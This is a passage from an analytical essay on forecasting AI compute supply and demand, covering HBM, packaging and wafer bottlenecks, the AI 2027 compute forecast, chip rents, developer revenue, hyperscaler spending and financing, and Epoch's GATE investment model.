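|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 million | HBM |
| Packaging doubles | 2.1 million | HBM |
| HBM doubles | 2.9 million | Packaging |
| HBM and packaging both double | 3.0 million | Logic wafers |
| Each chip needs 192 GB instead of 288 GB | 2.9 million | Packaging |

Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 37%, because packaging then becomes the bottleneck. Doubling packaging as well adds only another 5%, because logic wafers then become the limit. To use all the extra memory, AI chips would need about 35% of the logic wafers instead of 25%. In the last row, the bottleneck moves without any new capacity, so a forecaster has to predict the design of future chips as well as what factories will be able to make.

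A model that uses the central estimate for every input will also forecast too much output on average. Suppose two inputs are each equally likely, independently, to allow 2 million or 4 million chips. Each allows 3 million on average, so the model forecasts 3 million. But output reaches 4 million only when both inputs are high, which happens a quarter of the time, and is otherwise 2 million, so it averages 2.5 million. A modeller can avoid this bias by drawing all the inputs at random from their ranges many times and taking the minimum in each draw.

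### How much of each component goes into AI chips

The share term is hard to observe because suppliers don't publish a full breakdown of their output by final use. Epoch AI estimates it for four American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, by calculating the amount of each component that their chips required as a fraction of the total supply.

Epoch estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and dividing by TSMC's 90% market share gives a world supply of about 445,000. Epoch's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for 2025 are 4–13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, possibly because Epoch uses one fixed price for all customers and quarters. For HBM, Epoch estimates total revenue by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue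 by its estimated market share, then checks the yearly totals against industry figures of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

On the demand side, Epoch multiplies the number of chips sold by the number of components in each and shifts the result earlier by the manufacturing delay. It then adds chips that were made but not sold, of which there can be many. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. It also wrote off some 600,000–700,000 H20 chips, which US export restrictions stopped it from selling in China.

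By this method, the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. They used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. These shares indicate how much AI chip production could grow by taking components from other buyers. Without any new capacity, a buyer using 10% of a component's supply could in principle increase its use tenfold, while one using 90% could increase it by only 11%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs.

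The quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from packaging to HBM. The four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68% in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

A low share does not always mean that a component is plentiful. In late 2024, about 36% of HBM supply, worth $2.65 billion, did not go to the four designers. Epoch AI thinks much of this reflects stockpiling by Chinese companies before US export controls took effect. The estimates also depend on the method. In March 2026, Epoch assumed a 16-week delay for logic and put the 2025 shares at over 90% for packaging and about 12% for logic. The later version uses ten weeks and gives 87% and 10%. These revisions are small compared with the gap between logic and the other two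 components, so the conclusion about the 2025 bottleneck is much more reliable than any single percentage.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The best-known AI forecast with a supply-chain model behind it is probably AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, projects the world stock of AI compute from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Romeo Dean reaches this number by multiplying two growth factors:

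1.35 (performance per unit of chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.25x a year

Dean uses area because a larger die needs more of a wafer. Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in late 2026, should be about six times as fast as the H100, but it has about 2.4 times the area. Performance per unit of area therefore improves 2.5x over three years, which matches a rate of 1.35x a year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
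|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip area produced (million H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year's end (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. Production in 2027 accounts for 60% of the final stock, so the estimate of that stock depends mostly on the year furthest from the data.

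Dean's inputs have very different origins.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2024 | 5 million H100-equivalents | Estimate, with Nvidia at roughly 60% of the total |
| Performance per area | 1.35x a year | Extrapolation of an Epoch AI trend, with a check against Nvidia's plans |
| Packaging capacity | 2x a year | Judgment; TSMC reportedly expanded 2.5x in 2024 and planned 1.6x a year through 2026 |
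| HBM capacity | 2x a year | Judgment; the industry reportedly expanded 2.5x in 2024, and SK Hynix projected 1.6x growth in demand |
| Manufacturing difficulty | Growth divided by 1.2 | Judgment |
| Logic wafers | No limit through 2027 | Calculation from AI's small share in 2023 |
| Specialised inference chips | Performance per area of 2.4 in 2027 instead of 2.2 | Judgment, partly dependent on the AI 2027 scenario |
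| Data-centre power and spending | 62 GW and $1 trillion in 2027 | Results of the chip forecast, with no limit on either |

The model's structure is mechanistic, but its growth rates mostly come from extrapolation or judgment. Dean gives packaging and HBM the same rate, 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.65x a year. Because the rates are identical, the model can't represent the bottleneck moving from one to the other, which happened in 2025, and taking the minimum has no effect on the forecast.

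The deduction for difficulty reflects Dean's expectation that new packaging methods would lower yields and require changes to production lines, as well as memory makers' move from stacks of eight DRAM chips to stacks of 12 and 16. The size of the deduction is a judgment, and it greatly affects the forecast. Recalculating the yearly table with growth of 2x and no deduction gives a stock of about 164 million at the end of 2027. If capacity instead grows at the 1.6x that the companies projected, and the deduction still applies, the stock reaches only about 65 million. Dean's assumption of faster expansion and the deduction for difficulty nearly cancel out, leaving a growth rate close to the companies' 1.6x.

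Dean's model has no separate term for how much memory each chip needs. An H100 has 80 GB for its one large processor die, while a B300 has 144 GB per die. An increase of that size can use up most of a doubling in memory supply, and the 1.2x deduction may not cover it.

The assumptions about AI-driven progress have little effect on this part of the forecast. Dean expected AI companies to automate some chip design in 2027 and produce more specialised inference chips. Without this assumption, performance per area would be 2.2 instead of 2.4, and the final stock would be about 5 million lower.

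Dean expected logic wafers to limit growth only after 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm production, and some of those lines reportedly ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the existing capacity by 2027. Doubling 3% four times gives 48% rather than 40%, but the share is 27% if capacity also grows by 15% a year, as Dean expected.

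Once AI chips use most of the wafers that can be diverted from other products, AI chip production can grow only about as fast as fab capacity. Dean therefore expected annual growth to slow from 1.65x to around 1.25x after 2027. This is the most useful part of the model, since extrapolating past chip sales would not predict the slowdown.

### The bottleneck in late 2026

Memory was the tightest component at the end of 2025, and the evidence suggests it still is. SK Hynix, which supplies HBM to Nvidia, warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, citing a South Korean newspaper, reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it plans to make in 2027 (*Samsung почти разпродаде паметта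 си до 2029 г*).

SK Hynix benefits when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early, so its forecast should carry limited weight. Investors were less confident than the company. Its shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak despite record profits, partly because of fears that AI spending would slow. Purchases are better evidence because buyers risk their own money. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But contracts can make a shortage look worse than it is if buyers order extra as a precaution.

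Memory also makes up a growing share of a chip's component costs. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this share rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The late 2025 share could be from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates are off by as much as Epoch considers plausible. The four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025, while their total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion.

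Packaging capacity is tight again, but estimates of it differ considerably. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figures of over 130,000 and 200,000. The first pair implies growth of about 2.1x and the second about 1.5x. Dean's rates of 2x before the difficulty deduction and 1.65x after it both fall between them.

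Logic wafers have become scarce sooner than Dean expected. Sohail (2026) reports in *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* that by June 2026 TSMC was making up to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month and still couldn't meet demand from AI customers. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply in September.

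Dean's calculation may have missed this because it combined the 5 nm and 3 nm lines. Nvidia's Rubin uses the 3 nm process, which made up only about 41% of the combined supply at the end of 2025 by Epoch's estimates, and spare 5 nm capacity can't be used to make it. These reports don't prove that wafers now limit AI chip output. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined, so AI companies may still be able to outbid other customers for wafers.

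Testing may also limit chip production, and neither Dean nor Epoch models it separately. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If testing time per chip triples, the same equipment can test only a third as many chips. A model that omits an input will overestimate production whenever that input is the bottleneck.

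Memory, packaging and 3 nm wafers are all scarce, so the industry resembles the worked example, where doubling one capacity increased output by much less. More HBM would probably increase output, but other components could soon become the limit.

### When capacity responds to demand

The main objection to supply-chain models is that capacity isn't fixed. When a component is scarce, its price rises, suppliers switch production lines to it and customers pay for new lines. A model with fixed capacities will therefore underestimate output for any date far enough ahead for suppliers to respond. Epoch estimates that CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. A model that held capacity at the earlier level would have underestimated it by about 40% after one year.

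The fastest response is to redirect existing production. Memory makers are devoting a growing share of their resources to HBM, leaving less for phones and computers. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers and other industries asked the American government in June 2026 to address memory shortages.

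AI chip designers can win such contests because components are a small part of what their customers pay. Epoch estimates that the components of an H200 cost about $3,480, while Hopper chips sold for $25,000–32,000 in 2024. Even if all component costs doubled, the increase would be only 11–14% of the selling price. TSMC's customers are also turning to other foundries and to packaging and testing companies, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026).

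Customers also finance new capacity. According to Epoch AI, some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines and EUV machines. The German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) that Nvidia has agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also reports that the capacity reserved for Nvidia at Kinsus, which makes the substrates that chips sit on, should grow more than 3.5-fold.

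These responses take different amounts of time. The wait for packaging equipment used to be three to six months and is now as long as eight. GlobalFoundries, another contract chipmaker, has agreed to make interposers for TSMC, but expects to ramp up production only in the first half of 2028. A new $13 billion SK Hynix plant should start operating only in 2030, according to the Czech technology site Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026). A model with fixed capacities can therefore be reasonable for the next few quarters, but a model of later years has to include expansion.

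Modellers usually do this by giving each capacity its own growth rate:

C_i(t) = C_i(0) × g_i^t

Companies' plans provide some evidence for g in the near future, but they cover less of each later year. Nvidia has committed to $203 billion of purchases from suppliers in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, but only $92 billion in the following year, mostly because it hasn't signed all of that year's contracts yet. Plans also change quickly. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it originally estimated.

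For years beyond the plans, modellers choose growth rates based on past expansion or their own judgment, as Dean did. The forecast can then be as uncertain as a fitted trend. For example, the estimates of packaging capacity imply two different growth rates. Over three years, capacity would grow 9.8-fold at one rate and 3.6-fold at the other.

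## How is demand for compute modelled, and what does price do?

A supply-chain model estimates how many chips manufacturers can make, but sales and prices also depend on demand. Nobody records how much compute customers would have bought at other prices, so forecasters must infer demand from indirect evidence.

### Why sales do not reveal demand

Every recorded sale is a quantity that a buyer wanted and a seller could deliver at the same price. Suppose both sides respond to the price p in a simple way:

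quantity demanded = A × p^(−ε)

quantity supplied = S × p^η

The elasticity of demand, ε, is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. The elasticity of supply, η, is the percentage by which the quantity on offer rises. A and S set the levels of demand and supply at a fixed price. If A grows by a factor a each year and S by a factor s, then

price growth = (a/s)^(1/(ε + η))

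sales growth = s × (price growth)^η

With ε = 1 and η = 0.5, three very different markets all produce the 2.5x annual growth in sales of the earlier examples.

| Growth of demand at a fixed price | Growth of supply at a fixed price | Price after a year | Growth of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.8x | Doubles | 2.5x |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | Unchanged | 2.5x |
| 1.25x | 3.5x | Halves | 2.5x |

Economists call this the identification problem. A line through past sales fits all three rows equally well, but what happens next differs between them. In the first row, customers are competing for scarce chips. If growth in demand halved to 2.5x, sales would still double, and the main effect would be a smaller price rise. In the third, suppliers are already cutting prices to find buyers, and they would have to cut further if new factories opened.

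Price helps to tell these cases apart, but compute has several prices, which can move in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2025, better chip designs lowered the purchase price per unit of performance. In 2026 the rent for a given chip rose, which suggests that demand grew faster than the supply of working machines.

Forecasters model demand for compute in four ways. They count the tokens that AI services process, extrapolate the revenue of the companies that sell those services, add up the budgets of the companies that buy the chips, or calculate how much investment would be optimal. The first three methods start from observed data, so the identification problem affects all three.

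### Token demand against capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens customers want with the number existing chips could produce. It estimates supply as the tokens that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all served one model, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, which together made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that the chips run in racks of 72 and that each user gets at least 35 output tokens a second.

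A model serves a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and store intermediate results in a cache. During decoding, they produce the output one token at a time, and for each token they must read the model's weights and the cache from memory. Calculating speed limits prefill, and memory bandwidth limits decoding. Providers can overlap the two stages for different groups of users, so the time for a group is whichever is longer, total calculation or total memory traffic. For one GB200 rack with B simultaneous users, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000, the times in milliseconds are about

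calculation: 1.5 × B

memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × B

Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the weights, and all users in the group share that time. Adding users therefore raises output until the two times are equal, at about 869 users. Beyond that point, the rack produces 1,000 output tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

Real systems are slower than this estimate. Epoch AI calibrated a fuller version of the model against 111 test runs with Kimi K2.5, a closely related language model, and lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. The 27,000 GB200 racks could then produce about 11 billion tokens a second, and the GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion, though longer inputs reduce these figures sharply.

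| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

The middle row is typical of AI agents that write code, and long coding sessions can reach or exceed the last row. These levels are rough. Before calibration, the model overestimated speeds in the test runs by a factor of five on average, though by less in the fastest runs. The test systems were also much smaller than a full rack.

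Epoch finds that the world's total computing speed is growing 3.4x a year and its memory bandwidth 4.1x. The slower of the two limits capacity in the long run, so Epoch projects that capacity will grow 3.4x a year for a fixed model and request length.

The evidence on demand is weaker. Google reported that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research firm Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts had grown around 10x in a year. Epoch estimated that the roughly 14 million programmers worldwide who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month.

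The upper figure is eight times what the chips could produce with the longest inputs, but the total for all providers suggests a less urgent shortage. Google's count very likely includes input tokens, and Exponential View's probably does too. Chips that produce 6 billion output tokens a second from 25,000-token inputs also process 150 billion input tokens a second. With input tokens included, capacity was about 30 times the recorded use, and demand growing 10x a year would take roughly three years to catch up with supply growing 3.4x. Any shortage in 2026 must therefore come from factors this comparison leaves out. Developers use many chips for training, the leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and programmers' requests have become longer.

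The growth rates aren't fully comparable either. Tokens served is a measure of sales, so its growth reflects lower prices as well as higher demand. If tokens served grew 10x while the price per token halved, then with ε = 1, demand at a fixed price grew only 5x. Customers also moved some work to smaller models, which need less compute per token. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models processed the tokens and that its analysis ignores rapid improvements in efficiency. These improvements reduce the compute needed per token, but they also make tokens cheaper, which makes new uses worthwhile.

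Supply may also have grown faster than 3.4x. Epoch's later index for AI agents, described in the first section, rose 4.6x in the year to mid-2026. If demand grew 5x and supply grew 4.6x, the gap would almost disappear. Demand is plausibly growing faster than capacity, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

### The price that clears the market

Suppose, even so, that demand at a fixed price grows 10x in a year and capacity grows 3.4x. Customers can't use tokens that no chip has produced, so the price has to rise until they want only the available amount. If supply can't respond within the year, η is zero and the price formula becomes

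price growth = (10/3.4)^(1/ε)

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Price growth in a year | Growth of customers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7x | 29x |
| 1 | 2.9x | 10x |
| 2 | 1.7x | 5.8x |

The last column is the price growth times 3.4. Sales grow 3.4x in every row, and elasticity changes only how much customers pay.

Recorded sales do not reach the extrapolated demand. After three years, demand that grows 10x a year reaches 1,000 times the starting level, while sales reach 39 times, so using the demand line to forecast sales would give a figure about 25 times too high. At ε = 1, the price would also have to rise 25-fold, which is hard to believe. Long before then, customers would drop their least valuable uses, developers would cut the compute needed per token, or suppliers would add capacity. If suppliers added capacity with η = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, the price would rise 2.1x in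 the first year instead of 2.9x, and sales would grow 4.9x.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates elasticities from records of paid model use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Its preliminary short-run estimates are just above one. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price in the example would rise 2.7x a year. Customers usually adapt more over several years than in a few weeks, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher and the price rise smaller. The estimates are also for purchases of tokens from existing models, and developers' demand for chips to train new models may respond differently to price.

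Providers can also ration their service without raising prices. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user may consume more compute than the fee covers. According to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, providers respond by limiting usage and sending simple questions to smaller models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026. Under rationing, customers want more compute at the posted price than providers supply, so neither prices nor sales measure how much customers wanted.

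### What chip rents showed in 2026

Rents for chips are the closest thing to a market price for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the rise in hourly rents at about 30% by May. By late October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, rents since January had risen 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. These figures come from the price tracker Ornn, through the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), from iXBT, cites the same source but gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips. It also reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter before recovering, so the measured rise depends heavily on the starting month.

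Price levels are uncertain too. In mid-October, one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)). A forecaster who switched from the transaction index to the advertised rate would record a 29% price rise even if prices hadn't changed.

Rents alone can't show whether demand is growing 6x or 10x a year, because the answer depends on the elasticity, ε. On an index from Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks data-centre companies, the rent for Nvidia's B300 rose about 1.7x, from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026. Epoch's growth rates would produce that rise at ε = 2, but so would demand growth of only 5.8x a year at ε = 1.

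Economists try to solve this by looking for an event that shifts only one side of the market. One may have occurred on 16 November 2026, when the American government announced that data centres in several countries would need licences to buy advanced chips if they rent substantial capacity to Chinese customers. Operators then started looking for other customers for thousands of B300s, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. For buyers outside China, supply increased for reasons unrelated to their demand. By late November the B300's rent had fallen 7%, to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

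The fall would imply an elasticity of about 1.3 if the rule increased the capacity on offer to other customers by 10%, or about 2.6 if the increase was 20%. None of the reports gives the size of the increase, and Liquid Compute's chief executive said rents had already started to fall in October, before the rule.

Hourly rents for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but some long-term rents fell further. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, says an executive at one inference company saw multiyear rents for some advanced chips drop 30–40% within weeks. The export rule could explain much of this, but so could weaker demand or faster deliveries. Most compute is sold under private long-term contracts, so public prices cover a small part of the market. They are good evidence that compute was scarce for much of 2026, but they give little indication of how long the scarcity will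 last.

### From customers' revenue to compute

Revenue avoids one problem with tokens, because a dollar from a customer who uses a small model counts the same as a dollar from one who uses a large model. To turn revenue into demand for compute, a forecaster needs two more quantities:

compute demanded = revenue × (compute spending / revenue) / price of compute

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue of the two largest independent developers. OpenAI's rose from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Growth in their combined revenue has accelerated.

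| Date | Combined annual rate of revenue | Growth since the previous date, as an annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5x |

The total is slightly inconsistent because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye also see signs of a slowdown during 2026. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. They suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. They don't think it is reasonable to extend the trend to the point where AI revenue matches the world economy.

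Growth of 7.5x a year lies between the spending figures for ε = 1 and ε = 2 in the price table, so it is consistent with a shortage of the size Epoch describes. The two companies could also be taking customers from others, or charging more for better models.

The ratio of compute spending to revenue varies widely between companies, as figures reported by Epoch AI for OpenAI and Anthropic show. According to testimony by OpenAI's president, its compute spending will reach $50 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 figure. That may well exceed its 2026 revenue. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter, when its revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion, and doubled that spending in the second quarter. A forecast that applied OpenAI's ratio to Anthropic's revenue would have overestimated Anthropic's compute several times over.

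Timing weakens the link further. Axios notes that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Today's purchases therefore reflect expected revenue, and a company that overestimates its revenue will keep receiving chips after its sales have slowed.

### Budgets, cash flow and borrowing

A few very large companies, called hyperscalers, own the data centres that house most AI chips. Their capital expenditure is public, so analysts often use it to forecast purchases of compute. Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to the quarterly accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. The companies' combined capital expenditure grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23% a year.

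Combined with the continuing 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar, that spending growth matches the 2.5x growth in chip sales since 2024. But capital expenditure also pays for buildings and for computers unrelated to AI.

The two curves cross around the third quarter of 2026, after which the companies together would spend more than their operations bring in. Starting the cash-flow fit earlier, or adjusting for seasonal sales, moves the date by about a quarter. The date also varies greatly by company. On these trends, Oracle had already crossed by June 2026 and Amazon was crossing then, but Microsoft would not cross until late 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the amount left after capital expenditure, had fallen to $1.2 billion over the 12 months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

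Once capital expenditure exceeds operating cash flow, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 1.70/1.23, or 1.38, each year. Savings, new shares and debt would have to cover 28% of capital expenditure after one year and 48% after two. If the companies could spend only their operating cash flow, their spending would grow 23% a year, and their compute purchases would grow 1.8x a year instead of 2.5x. Over four years, compute purchases would grow 11x instead of 41x.

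So far the companies have found the money. FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, share sales and large leases. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports, and all five companies remain profitable. Epoch's curves also don't show whether AI investments will make cash flow grow faster, as the companies are betting they will.

Financial analysts expect growth in hyperscalers' capital spending to slow sharply after 2027. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the average forecast is $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. With flat budgets, purchases of compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. But analysts have had trouble forecasting even the current year. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about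 $730 billion in July. Their forecasts for 2029 may be flat mainly because companies have not yet announced budgets for that year.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

AI developers have less cash than hyperscalers and need outside financing sooner. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt to the project.

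About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, then covers most of the remaining losses on part of the debt.

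| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| A2, repaid first | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The difference of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. This is an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

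Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. The developers borrow against future rent from Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. Even with this support, the $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at leading developers. Anthropic's case supports this for the near term, especially because investors arranged much of the money before the company's revenue surged. But Anthropic is only one company, and an unusually successful one, and most of the debt for chips depended on a guarantee from a supplier that profits from the sale.

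That guarantee may be harder to expand than the lending. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 GW through 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, chips for 20 GW would cost $690 billion, and Broadcom would back about $600 billion of debt if it supported the same share as in this deal. A fall in demand for AI would also hurt Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's own sales all at once, so the guarantee would be weakest when lenders most needed it.

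According to an article in The Information, capital is already the main bottleneck. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have to borrow heavily to buy them. Both accounts can be right, because a small cloud company without a rich guarantor may fail to get a loan that Anthropic's suppliers can arrange. This affects the world total only if larger buyers don't take the chips that smaller ones can't afford.

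### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates how much investment in AI would be best for consumers as a group, whereas company budgets depend on what managers and lenders believe about future profits. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, divides the model into three parts. The first converts spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute, a measure that combines hardware with better algorithms. The second applies this compute to training and inference to determine which work tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" can perform them. The third combines these workers with people and other capital to produce the economy's output.

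Part of that output pays for more compute:

output = consumption + investment in AI + investment in other capital

An imaginary planner chooses each year's split to maximize the present value of all future consumption. More investment reduces consumption now but makes automation happen sooner. Adjustment costs make rapid expansion more expensive, but they do not restrain the planner much.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. That was about 24% of world output and about 60 times the five hyperscalers' total capital spending that year.

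The result follows from how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and in the model AI could eventually do all their work. As a rough illustration, suppose that spending $25 trillion now brings full automation forward by one year, from 16 years ahead to 15, and that the extra year is worth $50 trillion. At a discount rate of 5%, that year is worth about $24 trillion today, so the investment almost pays for itself. If full automation has only a 50% chance of being possible, the expected value drops to $12 trillion, less than half the cost.

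Epoch's own researchers doubt the result. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, called its immediate shift of about 20% of world output into AI unrealistic and advised against using its results as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho also consider its default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They tested two reasons why real investment might be lower. Assuming that AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits from their research barely changed the result. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced initial investment to about 15% of world output, which is still far above the actual level.

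They list further explanations, including future regulation or taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that the model is wrong in ways that investors can see. They say they can't tell which matters most, but they still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm that AI development might cause.

That inference is weak. Most of the expected return comes from the model's assumption that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task. An investor who rejects that assumption has no reason to spend on the planner's scale. The planner also needs no lender and faces no dominant chip seller, because Epoch chose not to model particular market structures. GATE therefore can't show when borrowing costs or chip prices would slow purchases. It is more useful for showing how investment could accelerate if companies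 became confident that AI would replace most human work, an acceleration that curves fitted to past budgets would not predict.

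## Can anyone tell in advance where an adoption curve will level off?

Usually nobody can tell from sales data alone where adoption will level off until growth has slowed a lot. Adoption of many new products follows an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first, then slowing and levelling off at a ceiling. Budgets, electricity or the number of worthwhile uses could each set such a ceiling for AI compute. A long-range forecast depends heavily on the ceiling's height, but the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about it.

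### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest S-curve is the logistic. If N is the quantity in use at time t, then

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

N₀ is the starting quantity, K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate while N is far below K. The bracketed term in the first equation is the unfilled share of the ceiling. It starts close to one, so early growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

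Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, published a model in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting a product:

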